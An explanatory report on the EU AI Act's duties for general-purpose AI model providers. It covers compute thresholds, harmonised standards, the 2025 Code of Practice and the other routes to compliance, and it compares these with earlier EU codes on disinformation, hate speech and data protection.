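# Standards for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

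## What must providers of general-purpose AI models do, and what would a standard add?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with AI systems in particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many different systems. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

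The chapter places duties on the provider of a model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider in California has the same duties as one in Paris once it offers its model in the EU. The statute describes most of these duties in only a sentence or two. The technical detail should come from European harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. No such standard exists for GPAI models. The Commission had not requested one as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. For now, a voluntary document provides this detail, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code).

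### What every provider must do

Article 53 sets out four duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives their current wording. First, a provider must write technical documentation of its model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Second, it must prepare documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties under the Act. Third, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting notices by which rights holders opt their works out of data mining. Fourth, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the AI Office's template.

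Annexes to the Act list minimum contents for both sets of documentation, so a provider at least knows which headings to fill in.

Open-source providers have fewer obligations. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on its architecture and use, need not prepare either set of documentation. If it is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

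The Commission reads this exception narrowly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A provider also loses the exception if it charges for access, or if it hosts the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

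### What the most capable models add

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

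artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the duties briefly. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents, meaning events involving AI that lead to grave harm of a kind defined in the Act, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, with cybersecurity at an "adequate" level.

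At this tier the open-source exception does not apply, so a company that releases its model's weights publicly must still meet every obligation in both articles. The duties start when the large pre-training run begins, because the Commission counts a model's life from that point. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue until the model is out of use.

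### Which models fall under which duties

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model contains no number, so the European Commission's guidelines set a threshold that companies can check. It is based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act's GPAI chapter even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be covered.

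The AI Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure (European Commission, *Article 51*).

Some arithmetic makes the two numbers less abstract. For an ordinary large language model, training compute comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, weights among them) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. One of the Commission's own examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. That gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower line. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would land at about 10^25. In hardware terms, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need a little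 over three weeks to get there.

Providers should count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, including samples they later discard, as well as the main training run. The total excludes compute for safety evaluations and failed experiments. An estimate within 30 per cent is accurate enough. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original.

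A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will cross it, so it may have to notify before training has finished. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, but it must show this. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the Article 55 duties, which still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

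The 10^25 threshold may no longer be right. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review, though it was still 10^25 in the Act as amended to 27 July 2026. The number is fixed, but it is used to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that level changes every few months. A growing number of companies therefore have models that pass the threshold but are well behind the frontier, and they must either accept the heavier duties or argue that the duties should not apply to them.

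### When the duties took effect

The duties arrived a year before the power to enforce them. The main dates, most of them in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on GPAI providers began to apply. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- 27 July 2026: the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. As FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, it left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 alone.
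- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI providers.

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the start of these powers as the end of a grace period. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €3 billion, so the exact meaning of words like "adequate" matters a good deal.

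### How EU law uses standards

The plan to have standards define such words comes from product safety law. Until the mid-1980s European legislators tried to write technical specifications into the laws themselves, one product at a time, and every government had to agree. In May 1985 the member states settled on the "New Approach", in which the law states only essential requirements (the outcomes a product must achieve) and standards bodies work out the technical detail.

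Toy safety is an example of how standards support EU law. The law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale, and the standard EN 71-1 turns this into a test. A laboratory pulls on the toy with a set force, then tries to fit the toy, and any piece that came off, into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. If anything fits entirely inside, the toy fails. Manufacturers may prove safety in another way, but most prefer to use this test. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) places the AI Act in this tradition, which also includes the CE mark that products carry when they meet EU rules. GPAI models carry no CE mark, but the Act still gives harmonised standards a role for them.

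Three organisations may write such standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, covers most products and services. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write European AI standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies.

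The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how a standard gains legal effect. The Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal decision asking the standards bodies for standards on specified topics by a set date. The committee drafts them, with Commission officials observing. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

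So far the Commission has used this route only for high-risk AI systems, which are either put to a use that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, or serve as safety components of regulated products. Its request of May 2023 led to work on ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legislators cited the delay in the recitals of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as a reason for changing the Act.

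The first of these standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider of high-risk systems organises its controls, records and responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties it to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that its aims and definitions did not match the Act and asked for a new one. GPAI providers may well borrow ideas from this work, although none of it was written for Articles 53 and 55.

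### What "standardised protocols" leaves open

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify any protocols or tools. As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing.

A provider that wants to know whether its model could help someone break into computer networks must first choose from many possible tests, including quiz questions about security, staged exercises and attacks on a realistic copy of a company's network. It must then decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. Suppose one team gives the model fifty exercises in a plain chat window, with one attempt at each, and it solves 10 per cent. Another team gives the same model the same exercises, but adds a command line, allows a hundred attempts at each and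 has a specialist spend a week on the instructions. The model now solves 60 per cent. Both teams have evaluated the model and documented the work. The words "state of the art" in Article 55 probably count against the first team, but they do not settle how much effort would have been enough to comply. The article also does not specify whether 60 per cent is an acceptable result, or what the provider should do if it is not.

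Legislators had a decent reason to leave all this unspecified, because tests for AI models go out of date quickly and a list in a 2024 statute would have been stale before the duty applied. But the phrase implies that standardised protocols already exist for providers to follow. In guidelines published two weeks before the duty took effect, the European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. It added that the AI Office might have to work out a common approach, which comes close to conceding that the protocols did not yet exist.

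A standard could supply what is missing, but how much would depend on the kind of standard. A process standard, such as EN 18286, prescribes what an organisation does. Such a standard might require a provider to test before release and after every major update, have someone outside the development team review the results, and keep the records. A process standard can be written without agreement on how to measure danger, but a company could follow it faithfully and still use poor tests.

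A measurement standard specifies how to obtain a result, so that two competent laboratories testing the same model get about the same figure. In the network example, it would set the exercises, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. The rules that set the width of the toy cylinder and the force of the pull are measurement rules too.

A performance standard prescribes a result. For toys, the rule is that nothing may fit inside the cylinder. For a model, the standard might cap the share of attacks it can complete, or set a minimum share of harmful requests that its safeguards must stop. Whether a model meets such a limit depends on how the result is measured. With a ceiling of 20 per cent, the model in the example would pass one team's test and fail the other's.

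## What legal weight do standards, codes and other means of compliance carry?

A provider must meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55 whether or not anyone has spelled them out in detail. A standard or code does not change those duties, but it affects how a provider can show that it has complied and how hard it would be for the Commission to show that it has not.

The Act contains five routes to compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of each. Two of them depend on an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts to apply a law. A committee of national officials votes on the measure before the Commission adopts it.

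| Route | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | What it proves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Articles 40, 53(4) and 55(2)) | A European standards body; the Commission then cites it in the Official Journal | Nobody | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | When the Commission withdraws the reference |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Its drafters; the Commission then assesses whether it is adequate | Nobody by law, though signatories promise to follow it | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | When a harmonised standard replaces it |
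| Alternative adequate means (Articles 53(4) and 55(2)) | The provider itself | Nobody | Whatever the provider can persuade the Commission of | No fixed end |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission, by implementing act | Every provider must follow them or justify an equivalent | Presumption of conformity for the duties they cover | When the Commission cites a standard on the same duties |
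| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The Commission, by implementing act | All GPAI providers | The Act is silent | The Act is silent |

### Harmonised standards

Suppose the Commission suspects that a company's testing was too weak for Article 55. If the company followed a cited standard on testing, the Commission must presume that the testing was good enough unless it has evidence to the contrary. Lawyers usually treat such a presumption as rebuttable, so the Commission could still win, but it would be arguing against a document that it had checked and cited itself. It would more naturally withdraw the reference, or restrict it to the parts of the standard that are still sound.

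Under Article 40(1), the presumption of conformity covers Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's GPAI chapter (Articles 53 to 55). It does not cover Section 1, which contains the rules on which models pose systemic risk and on notifying the Commission about them. A company that follows every standard listed in the Official Journal therefore gets no presumption that it was right to treat its model as one without systemic risk.

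Even within Articles 53 to 55, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). A standard on cybersecurity alone would help a provider with one of the four duties in Article 55. The provider would still have to show that it meets the duties on model evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting.

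The same limit applies within a single duty. A provider that follows a process standard can claim the presumption for how it organises its testing, but not for its choice of tests, which the standard does not cover. European standards of this type normally include an annex that matches their clauses to articles of the law, so a provider can see where the presumption ends.

A partial standard also creates a problem for providers that rely on the Code. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow them to do so "until a harmonised standard is published", without repeating the words "to the extent". On a literal reading, a standard on cybersecurity would leave providers worse off, because they could no longer rely on the Code for model evaluation even though no standard covered it. The better reading is that a standard ends reliance on the Code only for the duties that the standard covers.

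The word "published" also needs a sensible interpretation. EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk systems, came out in July 2026 but became a harmonised standard only in October. If a GPAI standard followed the same timeline and the Code lapsed when the standard came out, providers would have neither the Code nor a harmonised standard for three months. The Commission's guidelines describe a code as temporary but do not settle either point.

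Recital 117, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* prints in full, appears to make the presumption depend on the AI Office first judging a published standard "suitable to cover the relevant obligations". Articles 40, 53 and 55 contain no such condition. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they explain its purpose but are not binding. EU courts use them to interpret the law, but a recital cannot add a requirement that the articles lack. A provider that followed a cited standard would therefore have a strong claim to the presumption without a separate finding by the AI Office.

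In practice the difference is probably small, because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which must check a standard before citing it. Article 56(8) also already requires the AI Office to help assess available standards. The recital most likely describes which officials will do the checking.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained that the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards, for example when assessing cybersecurity or governance. If the Commission has not cited an international standard, a provider can therefore still offer its use of that standard as evidence of compliance, but cannot claim a presumption of conformity.

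### What the Code gives its signatories

According to the Code's stated objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could therefore find a signatory in breach of Article 55 even if it agreed that the signatory had done everything in the Code.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code of Practice meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported. The AI Board, which consists of member state representatives, made its own assessment. The Commission can still change its position. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the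 Code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation.

Signatories to the Code mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. The European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it expects to trust them more because they will be open about their measures. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties in that chapter. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk may still sign up to the safety commitments.

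Legal commentary often overstates the Code's legal effect. In a note on the first draft, LexisNexis wrote that following a code brings a "presumption of conformity" until formal standards are in place. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) correctly states that signatories can use the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, but that doing so does not give them this presumption. The mistake is easy to make because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) deal with codes and standards in consecutive sentences but attach the presumption only to standards. A company that made this mistake would expect the burden of proof to fall on the Commission, when it stays with the company.

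### The dispute over "approved" codes

Until July 2026, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Code had any legal effect, because the Act did not specify which of two procedures made a code "approved". Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" or comply with a standard must demonstrate compliance by other means. Article 56(6) originally contained both procedures. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published their finding. In the other, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU.

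The wording favours the implementing act, because the verb "approve" appeared only in that procedure. In April 2025, while the Code was still in draft, an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it by implementing act. The Commission's FAQ on the Code also supported this reading. On this reading, the Code was only well-informed advice when the GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, because the Commission had adopted no such act.

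The structure of the Act favours reading "approved" as a reference to the adequacy assessment. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) begin by allowing providers to rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56", with no mention of approval. An assessment is also a fairly light procedure, which suits the modest effect of helping signatories demonstrate compliance, while a formal act with a committee vote suits the larger effect of general validity. EU data protection law separates the two steps in a similar way. The European Commission adopted this reading in its guidelines, eight days after the Code came out. It seems the stronger of the two readings, although Article 56 does not call the assessment an approval.

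The Act did not define general validity, so nobody established what it would have added. It might have made the voluntary Code the only accepted way of showing compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. But approval could not have created new duties, because under EU case law an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it applies, as Verfassungsblog stressed.

The AI Omnibus ended the Commission's power to approve a GPAI code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows both the old and new versions of paragraph 6. Legislators wrote in recital 41 of the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption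 of conformity". They added that providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has found it adequate.

The Act's drafting on codes is untidy. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2) as one of the provisions that let providers rely on codes, but that paragraph is about the representatives that foreign companies appoint in the EU. Legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). They also left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving a GPAI code, so the only sensible reading of the word is "found adequate".

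A second code under the Act covers marking and labelling AI-generated content, including deepfakes, under Article 50. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the Board found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, about a month after its publication. Here too, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the Commission has explained that without the adequacy finding, doing so would not have the same "legal and supervisory value".

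### Proving compliance another way

A provider does not have to use a standard or the Code, but one that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means its own policies, tests and records. Read literally, this rule applies to any provider that does not follow a code "or" does not comply with a standard, which today would include every signatory of the Code because no standard exists. Recital 117 makes it clearer that alternative means are intended for providers that have no code or standard available, or choose not to rely on one.

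The European Commission expects a provider that does not follow the Code of Practice to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. It also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. The provider will typically have to supply more detail, including about changes to its models.

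None of this is formally a penalty for refusing to sign the Code, and a company may argue that its own methods are better. But if it follows the Commission's suggestion, it will have to make that argument by explaining each difference from the Code, so the Code becomes the reference point even for companies that rejected it.

### What the Commission could impose

The Commission can write technical detail itself only in narrow circumstances. Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They are also harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify that its technical solutions achieve a level "at least equivalent", whereas a provider that departs from a standard must show that its own methods are adequate.

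Two conditions must hold before the Commission can use this power. First, it must have asked a European standards body for a harmonised standard on the duties concerned, and that request must have failed in one of four ways: no body accepted it, the standards missed the deadline, they did not adequately address fundamental rights concerns, or they did not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard on those duties, with none expected within a reasonable period.

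The Commission has not requested standards for GPAI models, so it cannot yet use Article 41. Even if it expects the standards bodies to be too slow, it must first make a request and then wait for one of the four failures. The wait could be short if every body turned the request down. Otherwise it could take years. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the first missed deadline came almost two years later. A request for GPAI standards, which Article 40(2) envisages, would start the work on standards and give the Commission a possible way to write the rules itself if that work failed.

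Under Article 56(9), the Commission could adopt common rules as a fallback if the Code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. According to the European Commission, these rules would have applied to all GPAI providers. Companies negotiating over the Code therefore knew that the Commission could write rules without their agreement if the talks collapsed.

The drafters finished the Code in July 2025, and the Commission issued its favourable opinion one day before the deadline. It is unclear whether the Commission's power under Article 56(9) to set common rules has expired altogether. The provision treats an inadequate code in a separate "if" clause with no date, and the Commission must keep evaluating codes under paragraph 6. A later finding that the Code had fallen behind the technology could therefore arguably revive the power. Recital 117 supports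 the opposite reading because it applies a single time limit to both unfinished and inadequate codes. The Omnibus did not amend Article 56(9), so the ambiguity remains.

The Commission has some smaller powers. Under Article 53, it can amend the annexes that list what documentation must contain, and it can set methods for measuring training compute and energy use. It can also enforce the Act against one company at a time. But it currently cannot turn the Code's safety measures into general rules for companies that have not signed, unless Article 56(9) can be revived.

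### One question to three providers

Suppose the AI Office asks three companies, each with a model that poses systemic risk, to show that they properly evaluated whether their models could break into computer networks, as Article 55 requires. Company A followed a harmonised standard on such evaluations that the Commission had cited. (In reality, the Commission has not yet cited one.) Company B signed the Code. Company C did neither and used its own testing manual.

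Company A must show that it followed the standard. If the standard requires fifty exercises, a command line and a hundred attempts at each exercise, the company provides records showing that it met those requirements. The AI Office must then presume that the evaluation complied. If an official thinks a hundred attempts are too few, the objection is mainly to the standard, not to the company. But if the standard covers only evaluation, Company A must justify everything else itself, such as how it reduced the risks that the tests revealed.

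Company B must show that it kept its commitments under the Code, which include analysing each systemic risk and sending the AI Office a report on the model before release. The AI Office will focus on whether it did. If so, Company B is in a good position, but it has no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office may still conclude that a hundred attempts fell short of the state of the art.

Company C must describe its tests, argue that they satisfy Article 55, and probably compare its manual with the Code and justify the differences. Its manual may be better than either the standard or the Code, in which case it has complied with the Act, but it has to prove this from the beginning and can expect more requests for information.

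The AI Office can investigate providers whether they rely on standards, codes or other means of compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights and source code. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

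Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an infringement on a first look at the evidence. The presumption should make such a finding harder to reach against Company A. If the Commission later sends preliminary findings as a step towards a fine, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing.

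Suppose that each company has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, which makes the maximum fine €30 million for all three. Signing the Code does not lower this maximum, but the European Commission may, depending on the circumstances, treat commitments that a company has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. In an invented example, Company B might pay €12 million for a breach for which Company C would pay €20 million. The guidelines do not specify a discount, and Company C owes nothing merely for refusing to sign.

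Company A is presumed to meet the evaluation duty, and as long as that presumption stands, the Commission cannot fine it for breaching the duty. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company departed from the standard, that the standard did not cover the point in dispute, or that the evidence was strong enough to overcome the presumption.

The three companies could not give these answers at the same time, because once the Commission cites Company A's standard, Company B can no longer rely on the Code for its evaluations. Company B can then switch to the standard or present what it did under the Code as an alternative adequate means of compliance. If it does the latter, it has to make its own argument, as Company C does, but much of the paperwork is already written.

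## What did earlier EU codes of practice achieve?

The General-Purpose AI Code is a form of co-regulation, in which a law or public authority sets an aim, companies commit to ways of reaching it, and the authority monitors whether they keep their commitments. In pure self-regulation, companies monitor themselves. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) reports that some scholars use the term co-regulation only if a third party, such as campaign groups, also takes part.

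The EU already has codes on online disinformation, illegal hate speech and data protection. When the first two began, no EU law required companies to keep the promises they made under them. That changed later, so these two codes allow something close to a before-and-after comparison.

### The disinformation code

In 2018 the European Commission brought together platforms and advertising associations to write a code against disinformation. Disinformation here means false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Representatives of the media, universities and civil society could only advise. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The code had 15 commitments, including ones on political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers. Each company chose the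 commitments relevant to its services and reported on its own progress once a year.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited the code with getting the main platforms to label political adverts and put them in public archives before the 2019 European elections, which they had never done in the EU. Facebook showed about 444,000 such adverts there between March and September 2019, for which advertisers paid about €31.5 million.

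Other figures were harder to interpret. Facebook reported action against more than 600,000 adverts a month in the EU, but under broad rules that also covered low-quality and disruptive content, so nobody could tell how many involved disinformation. It also disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but that was a worldwide total. Separately, when users shared a political advert on Facebook, the label naming its sponsor disappeared.

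The Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly, that key terms lacked common definitions, that the commitments had gaps, and that self-regulation itself had limits. The code also lacked performance indicators, as Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* noted. Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, said it was time "to go beyond self-regulatory measures", EUbusiness reported.

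A much longer version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 measures and indicators for reporting on them. Large platforms now had to report every six months. EUbusiness reported that the code had 44 signatories by September 2023, including fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as companies.

Nine academics reviewed the first reports and found that 55 per cent of the answers to descriptive questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) also found that the platforms had only partly complied with their reporting duties. The code contained no penalty for leaving, and X, formerly Twitter, withdrew in 2023.

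### What happened when the code gained legal force

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July 2025.

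The Commission can now use the code as a benchmark when it decides whether a platform has done enough to address its risks. Independent auditors must check every year whether each very large signatory has kept its commitments. If they find a failure, the platform has one month to act on their recommendations.

But the auditors check only the commitments a platform has made, and in January 2025, as the conversion approached, the large platforms shortened their lists. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, found that the average platform service had signed up to about 77 of the 132 available items in 2022 and kept about 53, a fall of 31 per cent. Support for fact-checking fell by 64 per cent.

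LinkedIn cut the number of items it signed up to from 99 to 47. It dropped fact-checking, which it called disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation as a high risk. It cited "auditing challenges" for dropping other measures, arguing that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Google withdrew Search and YouTube from every fact-checking measure. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on condition that its competitors did the same.

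Democracy Reporting International reads the DSA as requiring a platform that leaves out a measure to show that whatever it does instead works at least as well, and an unexplained refusal to take part can count against the platform. Still, legal force immediately made each promise more burdensome, and companies made fewer of them.

The first reports under the converted code cover July to December 2025, according to CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, audits cover the code for the first time in the 2025–26 cycle. The previous cycle's audit reports came out in late November and early December, so on the same timetable the first audit findings on disinformation would come out at the end of 2026.

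Outside assessments have been unfavourable so far. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were not doing enough to fight disinformation in the first half of 2024 (reported in Desmarais, 2025, *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says*). *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that most of the promised cooperation had given them only a marginal role, with little idea of how their work influenced the platforms' decisions.

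### The hate speech code

The hate speech code began in May 2016 as a three-page agreement between the Commission and Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the posts that were illegal.

Unlike the first disinformation code, this one had outside testers. For about six weeks, usually once a year, campaign groups and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal under national law. They typically reported a post as ordinary users first. If the platform ignored them, they tried again through a channel reserved for trusted organisations. They recorded each response and sent the data to the Commission, which published the results. In 2022, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent the platforms 3,634 notices.

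| Results published | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90.4% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 60.6% | More than half |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Progress on combating hate speech online through the EU Code of conduct* (2019) and the next three from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The latest removal rate is from Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation*. The Commission changed its method for that round, so the rate is not directly comparable with the others.

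Removal rates rose quickly at first. Facebook removed 28.3 per cent of reported posts in the first round and 66.5 per cent in the second, about six months later. After 2020 average removal rates fell, and platforms began to remove a much smaller share of the posts reported by ordinary users than of those reported by trusted organisations. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in 2021 and 25.4 in 2022.

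Even the results from the good years may overstate how well the companies usually performed, because they knew roughly when the tests would take place. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period, one participant told Michalon. Several groups therefore ran their own tests at other times. In one project, platforms nearly always removed fewer posts within 24 hours than they had during the official rounds. In another, they assessed 98 per cent of reports in Estonia and Slovakia but 2 per cent in Romania. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the official tests but doubted that this changed how they handled reports. The samples differed, which could explain some of the gap, but several separate projects found the same pattern.

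A revised Code of Conduct became part of the DSA framework in January 2025. Signatories must review at least half of the monitors' notices within 24 hours and make their best efforts to reach two thirds. EUbusiness listed the two-thirds target among the new commitments. The first test ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the five platforms that received notices reviewed most of them within 24 hours, as promised.

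INACH, the network of campaign groups that coordinated the test, published less flattering figures. According to its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), YouTube reviewed only 20 per cent of ordinary users' reports within 24 hours and gave no sign of having looked at 74 per cent. The Commission noted that every platform except X classed a significant share of cases as disputed or as errors, often because the monitors had used the wrong reporting channel. Whether a company appears to have kept its promise therefore depends heavily on which notices are counted. INACH still found the results considerably better than in its previous exercise.

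Auditors have begun to examine this code too. Seven of its 12 signatories are large enough to face compulsory audits. Five of the seven included the code in their 2025 audit reports, according to Compact. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

### Data protection codes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a more formal system. Under Article 40, a trade association or similar body writes a code for its sector and submits it to a national data protection authority for approval. If the code covers several countries, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives an opinion before the code is approved. The Commission may then give the code general validity across the EU.

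Under Article 41 of the GDPR, an independent body monitors private companies that join a code of conduct. The data protection authority must accredit this body, which can suspend or exclude members that break the rules. Membership helps a company show that it complies with the GDPR, and authorities take it into account when they set fines, but they can still investigate members.

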